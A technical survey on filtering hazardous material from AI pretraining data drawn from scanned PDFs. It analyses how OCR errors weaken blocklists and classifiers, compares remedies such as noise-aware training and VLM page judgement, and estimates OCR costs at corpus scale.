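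Rathi and Radford filtered single tokens instead of whole documents. Like the DETER study, they used medicine as the stand-in, and they trained a classifier to label each token as medical or not. In one version, the medical tokens stay in the context, but the model isn't trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces them. With placeholders, a model with 1.8 billion parameters predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with 1/7,000 of the computation. With whole documents removed instead, the fraction was about 1/30.

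Token filtering would suit the baking handbook with one page of recipes, because the other pages could stay in the corpus. In a multimodal corpus, though, hiding the recipes' tokens changes only the transcript, so the developer would also have to blank out that part of the page image. This is possible if the OCR software returns the text's coordinates.

Large developers such as Moonshot also filter, but the three research teams that published details all worked with digital text. One used scientific papers and web pages, another used documents written by a language model, and the third used educational web pages.

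### How OCR errors defeat a word search

A word search finds a term only if every character is right. If OCR misreads each character with a probability equal to the CER, and the errors are independent of one another, a term of L characters survives with probability

P(term survives) = (1 − CER)^L

Suppose the blocklist for bread contains "sourdough bread" and "wholemeal flour", each 15 characters long including the space. At a CER of 5%, the probability that OCR transcribes a given occurrence correctly is 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46. A slide that mentions each term once goes on to the classifier only if both are transcribed correctly, which has a probability of 0.46² ≈ 0.21. The word search would therefore miss the slide about four times in five, even with 95% of the characters in the transcript correct.

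Repetition changes the result completely. If a document contains ten copies of each term, the search needs only one good copy of each:

[1 − (1 − 0.46)¹⁰]² ≈ 0.996

| CER | One copy survives | Slide with each term once | Document with each term ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 86% | 74% | Almost 100% |
| 5% | 46% | 21% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 21% | 4% | 81% |
| 20% | 4% | 0.1% | 9% |

The last two columns give the chance that the document reaches the classifier, assuming two different terms have to match. O'Brien and colleagues don't say whether two copies of one term would also count. If repeats do count, long documents are even more likely to reach the classifier, but the slide's chances stay the same.

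The real blocklist reached 98% recall on scientific papers and rewritten versions of them, most of which probably contain many listed terms. Slides and screenshots have far fewer words, so the word search is weakest on the files that most often need OCR.

OCR is more likely to read shorter terms correctly. At a CER of 5%, it reads the five-letter "knead" correctly with probability 0.77. Terms in the published sample from the biology blocklist range from 5 to 56 characters, and at the same CER, OCR would read the longest correctly about 6% of the time.

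#### When errors cluster

Real OCR errors are correlated. A fold or a blurred patch ruins several neighbouring words and leaves the rest of the page intact, and some failures ruin a whole page.

In the extreme case of clustering, OCR loses one page in twenty completely and transcribes the others perfectly, so the average CER is still 5%. The bread slide now reaches the classifier 95% of the time instead of 21%, because its two terms are either both transcribed or both lost. The long document does worse if all its copies are on one page. Its chance falls from 99.6% to 95%, which makes a miss about twelve times as likely.

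An OCR model can also make the same error each time a word appears. If it consistently replaces an unusual name with a more common word, all ten copies are wrong, so repetition doesn't make a correct reading more likely. Blocklists consist largely of unusual words, so OCR may misread their terms more often than the average CER suggests.

The simplest remedy is to skip the word search for OCR transcripts and send all of them to the classifier. The word search exists only to save computation, and a developer who has already run OCR may find the extra computation for classification acceptable.

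### How learned classifiers cope with noise

A learned classifier does not depend on any single word, and older studies found that such classifiers tolerate errors well. *Training and Prediction Data Discrepancies* (Apostolova and Kreek, 2018) summarises several of these studies. Agarwal and colleagues (2007) added simulated spelling mistakes and speech-recognition errors to documents and found little or no loss of accuracy even at 40% noise. Taghva and colleagues (2000) found that real OCR errors had a minimal effect on naive Bayes, a simple classifier that adds up evidence from separate words.

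In their own experiments, Apostolova and Kreek trained classifiers on noisy data and tested them on clean documents. They cut training documents short, mixed in unrelated text and gave some documents wrong labels, and the classifiers still worked well. This result is less relevant to hazard screening than it looks, because a screener usually applies a classifier trained on clean text to transcripts full of errors.

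Newer tests on transformers, the type of network behind ModernBERT and most current language models, are less reassuring. In *Evaluating BERT-based Scientific Relation Classifiers for Scholarly Knowledge Graph Construction*, Jiang, D'Souza and colleagues (2023) tested how well SciBERT, a network pretrained on scientific papers, classifies the relation between two terms in a sentence, such as whether one is a part or a kind of the other.

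The researchers replaced some words in computer science abstracts with misreadings that OCR software had made in books from 1700 to 1922. "System", for example, became "syftcm". The F1 score, which started near 80, fell by 4 to 7 points with about 18% noise and by 19 to 23 points with about 49% noise.

If these percentages are shares of wrong words, and words average five letters, the independence formula gives a CER of roughly 4% for the lighter noise and 13% for the heavier. Such a classifier would then lose a few points on a decent scan and about a quarter of its score on a bad one.

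In *Robust Learning for Text Classification with Multi-source Noise Simulation*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2021) used real OCR output to test how well a classifier finds figures of speech in Chinese schoolchildren's essays. More than twenty people copied the sentences by hand and photographed them, and two commercial OCR programs transcribed the photographs with error rates of 3.4% and 6.1%. The table shows how many sentences a BERT classifier found in the noisier program's transcripts.

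| Figure of speech | Sentences that contain it | Found in clean text | Found in OCR text | Found in OCR text after training on noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaphor | 156 | 130 | 124 | 135 |
| Personification | 64 | 53 | 47 | 47 |
| Parallelism | 48 | 36 | 29 | 35 |

Precision barely changed, so the loss was mostly in recall. For a safety filter, losing recall is worse than losing precision, because the classifier misses items without any sign that it has done so. The counts are small, however, and a difference of six or seven sentences could be partly due to chance.

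OCR errors most affect tasks that depend on names. *MultiOCR-QA* (Piryani, Mozafari and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Hamdi and colleagues in which the F1 score for recognising names in text fell from 90% to 50% as the CER rose from 2% to 30%. In the paper's own experiments, large language models also did worse at answering questions about old English, French and German documents when given raw OCR text instead of corrected text.

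#### Why broad topics survive

The older and newer results fit together if the difference lies in how much evidence a decision has to draw on. A naive Bayes classifier makes this easy to see, because its score is a sum over the words in the document:

score = log(prior odds) + Σ log [P(word | bread) / P(word | other topics)]

A chapter might contain 30 words such as "flour", "oven" and "crust", each of which adds 0.5 to a classifier's score, for a total of 15. If OCR destroys 40% of them, the score falls to 9. With a threshold of 3, the classifier still has more than enough evidence to identify the chapter as being about bread.

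Now suppose the classifier has to separate recipes from histories of baking. "Flour" and "oven" occur in both, so they add nothing to the score. If only two words in the passage point to a recipe, and each adds 2, the passage needs both to clear the threshold of 3. When OCR destroys 40% of words, both survive only 36% of the time.

Hazard classifiers have to recognise that a page is about biology, which is easy even on a poor scan, and they also have to tell hazardous biology from ordinary biology, which is harder. The filters of O'Brien and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues need to do the second task because they have to leave ordinary biology in the corpus. The reassuring studies of topic classification cover only the first task.

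Jiang and colleagues' results support this explanation. The classifier handled the relation "is used for" best, which was also the most common relation in its training data. Its performance fell most on comparisons, "part of" relations and "kind of" relations, where the meaning often depends on a few small words.

Misspellings also cause problems for transformers because these models split unfamiliar words into fragments. If OCR misreads "Knead" as "Knced", a transformer might split it into "K", "nc" and "ed", none of which is related to bread. The surrounding words can make up for this if enough of them are intact.

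The plausible substitutions that current OCR models make are probably easier for a classifier to handle, because they usually preserve the topic and much of the vocabulary. Lost pages and hallucinated passages are more serious, because a classifier can't find evidence that is missing from the transcript.

#### The threshold matters

A page's score can fall a long way and the page will still be flagged if the threshold is low enough. If a clean transcript of the bread slide scored 0.97 and a garbled one 0.60, Chen and colleagues' threshold of 0.939 would miss the garbled one. O'Brien and colleagues' threshold of 0.0105 would miss it only if its score fell almost to zero. This comparison is only illustrative, because two classifiers can use the same scale differently. But within one classifier, lowering the threshold for OCR transcripts is an easy way to recover recall.

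A lower threshold also removes more harmless text. When O'Brien and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.0105 to 0.5, the share of documents removed from the last phase of training data fell from about 5% to 2%.

To choose the threshold, a developer could print a few thousand labelled documents, scan them at several levels of quality, run the usual OCR software, and measure the classifier's recall at each level. This would be inexpensive because the labels already exist, and it would replace most of the guesswork above with measurement.

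### False alarms on garbled and old text

OCR noise can also raise a harmless document's score. Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem in *Toxicity of the Commons* when they wanted to screen Common Corpus for hateful and violent language. Much of that collection consists of old books and newspapers scanned by libraries. The researchers tried an existing classifier trained on modern web text and looked at the highest-scoring passages.

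The classifier gave a toxicity score of 0.99 to a Bible passage about food and tithes, and 0.97 to a French text about the inscriptions on church bells, which was mostly in capitals and had garbled accents. It also had trouble with a newspaper page that contained the words "fear, hate and strike" in advice on managing staff.

These examples show that the classifier was unreliable on such material, but they don't isolate the effect of OCR. The Bible passage was archaic but cleanly transcribed. The bell text was in French, in capitals and garbled, and any of the three could have raised its score.

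The team built a replacement called Celadon. They first had Llama 3.1, a large language model, score two million passages in nine languages from 0 to 3 on five scales: violence, and bias based on race or origin, sex or gender, religion, and disability. They then trained Celadon, a much smaller network, on about 640,000 of those passages. Celadon rated 100,000 passages in 5 minutes, while Llama took 205 minutes.

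Celadon adds up the five scores. A passage with a total of 7 or more goes to a language model for closer inspection, and most passages with a total of 3 or less pass untouched. The researchers set these limits high because public-domain text is scarce and they didn't want to lose much of it.

On passages it had not seen, Celadon's scores agreed with Llama's 70% to 75% of the time, after weighting for how rare the higher scores are. This figure measures only agreement with another model, and human annotators had checked just 15 passages, which were used to choose and instruct Llama. Celadon may plausibly make fewer false alarms than the old classifier on garbled text, but this is untested.

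A hazard classifier might make similar mistakes, because strings of capitals, digits and stray symbols in a bad transcript could resemble chemical notation or laboratory codes. The effect on precision depends on how rare hazardous documents are. In an invented example, 100 of 100,000 scanned documents are hazardous, and the classifier catches 90 of them. If it wrongly flags 1% of the harmless documents, it flags 999 of them, and its precision is 8%. If garbling raises the false-alarm rate to 5%, it flags 4,995 harmless documents and precision falls to 2%.

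A developer with plenty of web text may accept losing these documents, but they would mostly be old, badly printed or non-English works, so the corpus would also lose a particular kind of knowledge.

### Remedies

#### Approximate matching

A word search can allow for a few wrong characters. If it accepts up to k errors in a term, the chance of a match becomes

P(match) = Σ C(L, i) × CER^i × (1 − CER)^(L − i), for i from 0 to k

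where C(L, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the L characters. For a term of 15 characters at a CER of 5%, allowing one error raises the chance from 46% to 83%, and allowing two raises it to 96%. The bread slide would then reach the classifier 69% or 93% of the time, instead of 21%.

In *Fast Search with Poor OCR*, Badamdorj, Ben-Shalom and colleagues (2020) tested approximate search on typewritten German documents from the Nazi era. The scans were so poor that only about 60% of the words Tesseract produced were within two edits of the correct word. Comparing the search term with every word by edit distance gave a mean average precision (a measure of how high the right results rank) of 81.9%, but took 90 seconds per search. Comparing records of which letters occur in which part of each word gave almost the same score in 11 seconds.

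Both methods failed where OCR had produced no words, as on one very dark page. Speed would also be a bigger problem for a hazard filter, which has to look for thousands of terms in hundreds of millions of documents.

Matching that tolerates errors can easily confuse short terms with other words. "Dough" is one edit away from "rough", "tough" and "cough", and "yeast" is one edit away from "least" and "feast". Codes are worse, because a single character can change what they refer to. T55 and T65, for example, are different grades of French flour. A sensible rule would require an exact match for short terms and allow one or two errors only in long ones, which OCR also damages most often. Extra false matches do limited harm if a classifier checks them afterwards, but much more if a filter removes every match.

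#### Correcting the transcript first

Arnett and colleagues ran the correction model OCRonos on their scanned texts before rating them, and report that some errors remained. Correction brings a transcript closer to the clean text that most classifiers were trained on. It could restore "Knced" to "Knead", so that the word matches the blocklist again.

But it could also turn a damaged technical term into an everyday word, removing the only clue on the page. Running the classifier on the raw transcript as well avoids that loss, but it means classifying everything twice and getting false alarms from both versions.

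#### Training on noisy text

A classifier can also learn what OCR errors look like. Jiang and colleagues trained SciBERT on text with heavy noise and compared it with the version trained on clean text. These are the F1 scores on their largest dataset:

| Test text | Trained on clean text | Trained on heavy noise |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80.3 | 77.1 |
| About 18% noise | 72.8 | 74.9 |
| About 49% noise | 57.4 | 70.9 |

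Training on noisy text recovered more than half of the score lost on the noisiest text, but lowered the score on clean text by three points. With a smaller dataset, it lowered the score on clean text by almost 15 points and raised the score on very noisy text by only 2. A developer with few labelled examples would do better to keep the original classifier for digital text and train a second one for scans.

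Xu and colleagues combined clean and noisy training text. They generated OCR-like errors in three ways, one of which used a network that had learned from 40,000 pairs of true and misread text. Each training step then minimised

loss = α × classification loss + (1 − α) × distance between the outputs for the clean and the noisy copy

The second term penalises the classifier for changing its answer when only the spelling has changed. The method also focuses on the sentences where the classifier still treats the clean and noisy versions most differently. It recovered all the lost metaphors and most of the lost parallelisms, but none of the personifications (see the earlier table).

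Hazard filters could easily adopt this. O'Brien and colleagues already had a language model rewrite papers as articles, lectures and exams, because they feared that a classifier trained only on papers would fail on other kinds of text. A developer could add copies that had been printed, scanned and run through OCR. The noise should come from the OCR software the developer uses, since errors like "syftcm" are typical of old books and old programs and are a poor guide to the mistakes of a current model.

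Some copies will be so damaged that they no longer contain anything hazardous. Training the classifier to flag these would make it flag text just for being garbled, which is the mistake Arnett and colleagues wanted to avoid. The developer should drop such copies or relabel them.

#### Scoring every chunk of a long PDF

Scanned files are often long, and the hazardous part may be a single page. A hazard classifier that read only the beginning and end of a document, as Hugging Face's quality model did, would cover about 4% of a 200-page book with 500 tokens per page. It would almost certainly miss a hazardous recipe in the middle.

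O'Brien and colleagues avoid this by scoring every chunk and acting on the highest score. Their chunks are large, however. A one-page recipe would make up only about 6% of a full chunk of 8,192 tokens, and the harmless text around it could dilute the score. Smaller chunks reduce the dilution but give the classifier more chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flags a share f of harmless chunks, independently of one another, the chance that it flags a harmless book with n chunks is

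P(false alarm) = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If the false alarm rate per chunk, f, is 0.1%, a book split into 13 large chunks has a 1.3% chance of at least one false alarm, compared with 18% for the same book split into 200 single pages. Garbled text raises the chance further, because a bad scan affects most of a book's pages.

The developer can limit the damage by removing only the flagged pages and their neighbours instead of the whole book. Chunks should also overlap and run across page breaks, so that the classifier receives each recipe whole.

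## What an accurate transcript leaves out

An error-free OCR transcript would still omit everything on the page that isn't writing, along with much of the layout that gives the writing its meaning. This matters mainly for vision-language models, which train on the whole page.

### Diagrams, structures, charts and tables

Suppose a baking handbook has a flow chart with boxes for "Knead", "Sticky?", "Add flour" and "Bake", joined by arrows marked "yes" and "no". A perfect transcript contains the six labels but not the arrows, so it doesn't show which answer leads to "Bake". A row of photographs showing how to plait a loaf has no words, so its transcript is empty.

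Chemical structures are even harder to identify from a transcript, because many substances have nearly the same few labels. Chemists usually draw vanillin, which gives vanilla its flavour, as a hexagon with three groups of atoms attached, labelled HO, CH₃O and CHO. Isovanillin has the same three groups, but two of them have swapped places. Both drawings give the same transcript, which contains no name that a blocklist could match.

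From a chart of oven temperature against time, OCR returns the axis titles and numbers but not the curve, which contains the baking schedule. OCR keeps a table's words and numbers but can lose its columns. If only the rye loaf contains honey, the row may come out as "Honey 20", with nothing to show which loaf the 20 belongs to. OCR can also convert an image of an equation into correct markup, such as `h = \frac{w}{f}`, but a classifier may be unable to interpret it unless a nearby sentence explains that h is the hydration of a dough.

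Some of these losses matter more than others. A hazard classifier mostly needs to recognise what the text is about and that it gives instructions, and a table with muddled columns still contains its vocabulary. A figure in a research paper usually has a caption and pages of prose around it. The greatest risk is a figure with no surrounding text, such as a structure or a series of photographs saved as an image file.

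In *An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA*, Ak, Mohta and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy a model loses when it receives extracted text instead of page images. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same 135 PDFs in both forms and asked 1,082 questions. The table shows the model's accuracy by where the answer was on the page.

| Location of the answer | Extracted text | Page images |
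|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 48.8% | 49.5% |
| Tables | 61.6% | 51.5% |
| Figures | 28.6% | 45.6% |
| Charts | 25.3% | 48.6% |

Images and extracted text worked equally well for prose, but using text instead of images cut the score on charts by about half. On tables, text scored higher than images because the extraction software, MinerU, had preserved the rows and columns. With a plain parser that did not preserve them, accuracy on tables fell to 50.7%. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, did better with images even on tables.

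Answering a question about a chart is harder than recognising its subject, so a hazard classifier would probably lose less than these figures suggest.

### What developers discard on purpose

Some content is missing because developers chose to leave it out. Poznanski and colleagues let GPT-4o return no text for a page with only a photograph or diagram, and told it to leave out headers and footers. They also asked people comparing OCR tools to judge how useful the output seemed for training language models, not how faithful it was.

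Hugging Face made similar choices for FinePDFs. Its fast parser often produced tables with misaligned columns or missing headers, so the team trained small models on four versions of the data: tables left as extracted, all tables cleaned up, problematic tables removed, and all tables removed. Removing all tables gave the best scores. The team suspected this was partly because only two of its test tasks required understanding tables, and chose to clean only the problematic tables. For text inside pictures, it compared removing all of the text with keeping only text that contained a minimum share of letters, and tried several minimums. The results were close, and the team chose a minimum of 80%.

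These decisions suit language-model training, because a model learns almost nothing from a string of axis numbers. But such fragments may be the only evidence a hazard classifier has that a page should be checked more closely.

A developer can meet both needs by keeping two versions of each transcript. The cleaned version goes into the training data, and the full version, with table fragments and picture labels, goes only to the classifier. This takes some extra storage and probably causes some false alarms, but it requires no extra OCR.

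### Slides and screenshots

Slides can be hard to screen even when they contain only text. A slide on keeping a sourdough starter might read "Day 2: discard half, feed again", while the lecturer explains aloud what to feed it and the previous slide gives the quantities. The transcript of that slide contains neither "flour" nor "bread", so a blocklist would clear it and a classifier would have only six words to judge. A chat screenshot can be just as incomplete if it shows "same again but 20 minutes longer" without the earlier message it refers to.

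O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier on 67,517 hazardous documents, including 45,801 lecture transcripts, exams and articles that they had generated from scientific papers. They also added web documents that a larger model had labelled.

This should help with slides, but only partly. A lecture transcript contains the spoken explanation that a slide lacks, so it is more like a paper than a slide that reads "Day 2: discard half, feed again". Exam questions are closer to slides in length, but they are normally written to make sense on their own. The researchers could extend the method by having a model turn each paper into a slide deck with a few words per slide.

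The label should then apply to the whole deck rather than to each slide, because a classifier that learned to flag "feed again" by itself would flag a lot of harmless text. For the same reason, a developer should join a deck's slides before classifying them. This is easy if the deck was exported to PDF. If the slides are separate image files, the developer needs to have saved the URL of the web page each one came from, and can then group the images and add the page's title and nearby text.

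### When the words and the picture each mislead

Some images combine harmless words with a harmless picture to produce a harmful message. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) presents a test built around such cases. In its example, the sentence "love the way you smell today" is a compliment over a picture of roses and an insult over a picture of a skunk. The skunk picture is harmless when the caption is a fact about skunks.

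The full set has 10,000 memes. For many of the hateful ones, the researchers changed the picture or the words to make a near-copy that was not hateful. They supplied the exact text of every meme, so OCR errors played no part. Half the test memes were hateful, so guessing would score 50%.

| Input in 2020 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Picture only | 52–53% |
| Text only | 62.8% |
| Average of separate text and picture scores | 63.2% |
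| Best model that processed both together | 69.5% |
| Trained human annotators | 84.7% |

Averaging the scores of separate text and image classifiers barely improved on the text classifier alone. A developer therefore can't rely on a text filter for the transcript and an ordinary image filter for the picture to catch meanings that depend on the two together.

Later systems nearly closed the gap with humans. Velioglu and Rose (2020), in *Detecting Hate Speech in Memes Using Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches*, reached 76.5% on the separate test set of a public competition and came third. *Improving Hateful Meme Detection through Retrieval-Guided Contrastive Learning* (2023) reports 78.8%. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Before You Judge*, reached 83.5% with a seven-billion-parameter VLM they trained for the task. Without that training, the model scored 63.4%, about the same as the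 text-only classifier from 2020.

Picture-only classifiers have improved too. *Unpacking Hateful Memes* (2025) found that CLIP did much better with the image alone than with the text alone, probably because it can read the words in the image.

The benchmark's memes are an extreme case because Kiela and colleagues chose them to make text classifiers fail. A page from a technical manual rarely depends on irony, and its words normally reveal its subject. The benchmark shows that an accurate transcript can be insufficient, but its scores can't be used to estimate how often that happens with technical documents.

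### Adding descriptions to the transcript

One remedy is to have a VLM describe each figure and insert the description into the transcript. For the flow chart, it might write, "If the dough is sticky, add flour and knead again; if not, bake it." An existing text classifier can then process the description along with the rest of the page.

Pan, Quan and colleagues tested this approach on memes in *Read as You See* (2025). A small VLM first described each meme in general terms. If the meme showed people, the VLM then answered separate questions about attributes such as race, gender and disability. A text-only language model combined the answers into one description and judged it, with or without written guidelines on what counts as harmful.

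On the Hateful Memes set, two seven-billion-parameter VLMs that classified the images directly scored 60.4% and 64.2%. A 14-billion-parameter text model working from descriptions of the images scored 70.1%, or 72.5% with guidelines. Part of that advantage came from size, since a seven-billion-parameter text model scored 66.7% without guidelines. Across six sets of memes, the larger text model without guidelines beat the better of the two VLMs on three and lost on the other three. The guidelines sometimes mattered more than the choice between text and image. On HarMeme, they raised the text model's accuracy from 59.6% to 83.6%.

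Missing visual detail is probably the main problem for technical drawings, although it was not for memes, where descriptions from a stronger VLM hardly changed the results. *Index Light, Reason Deep* (Xu, 2026) compared two ways of answering questions about bridge drawings. A system that described every page in advance answered 24.3% correctly, and one that sent the relevant drawings to a VLM along with the question answered 65.6%. Much of the gap came from finding the right page, but Xu also argues that a general description written before the question is known is bound to omit details.

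The developer of a hazard screener knows in advance what to look for, so they can ask a VLM whether the figure shows a procedure, what substances it names and in what order the steps come, rather than ask for a general description. Pan and colleagues also asked specific questions, because VLMs trained to be cautious tend to write "a person" and leave out the sensitive attribute that makes a meme hateful. A cautious VLM might describe a technical figure in similarly vague terms.

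Adding figure captions to OCR text has had mixed results in document search. In *ColPali* (2024), a keyword search scored 65.5 out of 100 with OCR text alone and 65.1 with captions added. Captions raised the score on infographics from 62.9 to 70.0 but lowered it on a set of tables from 46.5 to 35.4. A model that compared page images directly with the query averaged 81.3. *Lost in OCR Translation* (2025) points out that the OCR text came from Tesseract, which is no longer state of the art, and that the test pages were unusually clean. *TSG Suggester* (2026) found that adding captions to troubleshooting guides for cloud software made search substantially worse. A hazard classifier doesn't have to tell similar pages apart, as search does, but generic captions can hurt both by diluting the useful text.

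### Judging the page image directly

The alternative is to give a VLM the page image and ask whether the page is hazardous. The VLM then receives the arrows, curves and columns directly, without a transcription step that could drop them.

Benkirane, Asenov and colleagues (2026), in *DISCO*, compared three ways of answering questions about documents. The scores show how often the output contained the right answer:

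| Documents | OCR, then a language model | VLM transcript, then a language model | VLM on the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forms and letters | 87.6% | 89.6% | 90.8% |
| Infographics | 75.4% | 71.1% | 78.5% |
| Multi-page documents | 56.2% | 55.5% | 49.8% |

Each set had fewer than 500 samples, so gaps of two or three points could be due to chance. The pattern is still plausible, because infographics depend most on layout and long documents most test a model's ability to handle many images. A hazard screener can avoid some of that difficulty by judging one page at a time, but it then misses procedures spread over several pages.

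A VLM can also overlook words that are plainly on the page. In *Found but Not Read* (2026), six VLMs received 16 page images and questions about them. Adding text blocks from the same pages raised every model's accuracy, even though the images already contained those words. The researchers generated the questions from written excerpts, which favours text, but the result is still a good reason to give the VLM the transcript along with the image.

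General-purpose models do not yet judge images reliably without training for the task. *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (2026) tested several on the 354 test images of HarMeme. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, got 78.8% right, compared with 83.6% for Pan and colleagues' text model with guidelines. Opus 4.6 might have done better with similar guidelines, and the newer models that have replaced it may do better.

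Training a VLM for this task requires labelled images. Developers of hazard filters have labelled text, but there seems to be no public collection of page images labelled for technical hazards and no published comparison of the two remedies on such pages.

### Cost, checking and reuse

Having a VLM judge page images directly can take less compute than it seems. Ak and colleagues' documents averaged about 27,000 tokens as extracted text and 32,000 as page images, and the VLM needs to write only one word to give a verdict. Describing an image takes many more output tokens, and Pan and colleagues' method needs up to seven VLM queries per meme, followed by two steps with a text model. But a developer who wants transcripts for training has to run OCR anyway. Direct judgement then adds a second pass over every page, while only figures need descriptions.

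Shrinking the images is a poor way to save money. When Ak and colleagues limited pages to 512 pixels on the longer side, Sonnet's accuracy fell from 50.8% to 29.6%.

Descriptions are easier to check because a reviewer can compare the sentence about sticky dough with the flow chart and see whether the VLM misread the figure or the classifier misjudged the text. Pan and colleagues used their model's written reasoning in this way to sort its mistakes into types, including missed visual details and excessive strictness. A VLM that judges the image can also explain its verdict, but that explanation may not be the real basis for it. Asking for an explanation can also reduce accuracy. In *Learn Before You Judge*, a model trained to explain before answering scored 72.0%, compared with 75.6% for one trained only to answer. Training the two skills in separate stages avoided this loss.

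Descriptions are also easier to reuse. If the developer changes the blocklist, the threshold or the definition of a hazard, the text classifier can run again on the stored descriptions, whereas with direct judgement the VLM has to process every image again. However, a new definition may depend on details that nobody asked the VLM to describe. A classifier trained on papers may also handle short descriptions badly, so it should be tested on them first. The developer should store descriptions separately from the transcript so that sentences the VLM invented don't end up in the training data.

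For most pages the transcript is probably enough, and descriptions are easier to add for a developer who already has a text classifier. Judging the image directly is more valuable where a description is likely to fail, as with dense drawings, chemical structures and images with very few words. olmOCR's output includes a field that marks a page as mostly a diagram, which can be used to find some of these pages. In a sample of the web PDFs used to train it, about 5% of the pages were diagrams. The field won't identify a small chemical structure on a page of prose, but a layout detector that draws boxes around pictures can.

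## What OCR costs at the scale of a training corpus

A developer can avoid many of the losses described so far by spending more: sending every file to OCR instead of sorting, running a second program on bad pages, or transcribing pictures that nobody needs as training text. The price depends on how long the software takes per page and what the machine costs to rent:

cost per million pages = 1,000,000 × seconds per page × hourly price / 3,600

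Blecher and colleagues report that Nougat took 19.5 seconds to transcribe six pages at once on an A10G, a mid-range Nvidia GPU. That is 3.25 seconds per page, or about 900 GPU-hours per million pages. Assuming the GPU rents for $1 an hour, transcribing a million pages would cost about $900.

RolmOCR, the model that Hugging Face used for FinePDFs, transcribed 5.17 pages a second on an H100 GPU. At that rate, a million pages take about 54 GPU-hours, which would cost $145 at the H100 price of $2.69 an hour that Poznanski and colleagues assumed in early 2025.

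Extracting a text layer needs no GPU. The fastest parser in Hugging Face's comparison, pypdfium2, took 0.0043 seconds per page. At that speed, a million pages take 1.2 hours on one processor core, which costs 6 cents if the core costs 5 cents an hour. Hugging Face chose Docling instead, because models trained on its output scored best. Even a slimmed-down Docling took 1.39 seconds per page, which comes to about $19 per million pages at the same rate. A developer who needs the text only for a hazard classifier could probably use the faster parser, since a classifier can work with somewhat disordered text.

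### Published prices

| Software | Date | Price per million pages |
|---|---|---|
| olmOCR on a rented GPU | Early 2025 | $190 |
| MinerU on a rented GPU | Early 2025 | $596 |
| Marker as an online service | Early 2025 | $1,250 |
| GPT-4o in batch mode | Early 2025 | $6,240 |
| GPT-4o with immediate answers | Early 2025 | $12,480 |
| Amazon Textract or Google Vision | March 2026 | $1,500 |
| Mistral OCR 4 in batch mode | June 2026 | $2,000 |
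| Azure Document Intelligence | October 2026 | About $10,000 |

The 2025 prices come from Poznanski and colleagues, who assumed that 20% of pages need a second attempt. Cardoso and colleagues collected the March 2026 prices and ignored volume discounts, which a customer with billions of pages would surely get. Mistral charges twice the batch price for immediate results, and its *Pricing* page lists the newer OCR 4.1 at the same $4 per 1,000 pages. The Azure price is from *Evaluating Cloud and Self-Hosted OCR Systems for Arabic, English, and French Documents* (2026).

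General-purpose models are still expensive for this work. *ParseBench* (2026) ran commercial models in a low-cost mode where possible and aimed for about one cent per page, or $10,000 per million pages. Setiawan and colleagues paid between half a cent and seven cents per page to process scanned dictionaries, whose pages are unusually dense.

The lowest credible costs for late 2026 come from small specialised models on rented GPUs. *LightOnOCR* reports 5.71 pages a second on an H100, or 49 GPU-hours and $131 per million pages at the same $2.69 an hour. Rangapur and colleagues' model, OCRia-1, parses about 10 pages a second on a B200, a newer Nvidia GPU. At that speed, a million pages take 28 GPU-hours and cost $139 at an assumed $5 an hour.

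With the same 20% allowance for retries, both models would cost about $160, not far below olmOCR's $190. The cost of running OCR on rented GPUs seems to have fallen only a little in almost two years, though the newer models are more accurate.

LightOn, the company behind LightOnOCR, has advertised a price of less than one cent per 1,000 pages, or $10 per million. At the speed LightOn gives, that price would require renting an H100 for about 20 cents an hour. The formula gives 13 cents per 1,000 pages, so the advertised price is probably a mistake.

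### Why estimates for similar software differ

GPU rental prices vary widely. *What Does the Model See?* (2026), a study of video analysis, lists an hour on an A100 GPU at $3.43 from Amazon, $3.67 from Microsoft and 0.081 Swiss francs at the University of Zurich's internal rate. Poznanski and colleagues assumed $1.89 an hour for the same type of GPU.

A faster GPU isn't always cheaper per page. Poznanski and colleagues found that olmOCR ran 3.4 times as fast on an H100 as on an L40S, but the H100 also cost 3.4 times as much to rent, so the price per page was the same. Cardoso and colleagues' own model, however, cost $1,328 per million pages on an L40S and $788 on an H200 with carefully tuned settings. Their L40S figure implies a rental price of about $2.24 an hour, compared with the $0.79 that Poznanski and colleagues assumed. At $0.79, the L40S run would have cost about $470 per million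 pages.

Processing many pages at once matters even more. In *Evaluating Cloud and Self-Hosted OCR Systems for Arabic, English, and French Documents*, olmOCR 2 took 12.2 seconds per page when given one page at a time. *LightOnOCR* measured the same model at 3.28 pages per second over a whole benchmark, which is 40 times as fast, though the hardware may also have differed. Speeds measured on single pages therefore can't be used to estimate how long a corpus would take.

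The software that runs the model also affects the price. Hugging Face ran RolmOCR with three such programs, at 3.04, 3.64 and 4.1 pages a second. Adding a check that stopped endless repetition raised the fastest to 5.17.

Looping pages also raise the cost of OCR by making it take longer. Cardoso and colleagues timed a general-purpose model on three sets of documents and calculated that it would have finished 4%, 10% and 42% faster if the looping pages had taken an average time. The loops also slowed down other pages, because they took up GPU memory the model could have used to process more pages in parallel.

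The estimates below could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, so a developer should time a few thousand typical pages on the intended hardware before setting a budget.

### The FinePDFs files

Hugging Face published no page count for the 368.8 million files it sent to OCR. At the CCpdf average of about 13 pages per file, they would have about 4.8 billion pages:

| Method | Price per million pages | Cost of 4.8 billion pages |
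|---|---|---|
| LightOnOCR-2, from its measured speed | $131 | $0.6 million |
| olmOCR | $190 | $0.9 million |
| Amazon Textract or Google Vision | $1,500 | $7.2 million |
| GPT-4o in batch mode | $6,240 | $30 million |

RolmOCR would need about 258,000 GPU-hours. That is eleven days on a thousand H100s, or $0.7 million at $2.69 an hour.

The page count is the weakest assumption. About a third of these files were refetched, and refetched files tend to be long. If the true average were 26 pages, every cost in the table would double.

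The same method gives a rough estimate of how much sorting saved. Running RolmOCR on all 1.29 billion files would have taken about 900,000 GPU-hours and cost $2.4 million. Sorting kept 918.5 million files out of OCR, which saved about $1.7 million, but extracting their text with Docling would have cost about $230,000. Hugging Face's classifier processed 7.8 files a second, so the 1.16 billion files it had to classify would take about 41,000 hours, or $2,000 if that speed was for a single core.

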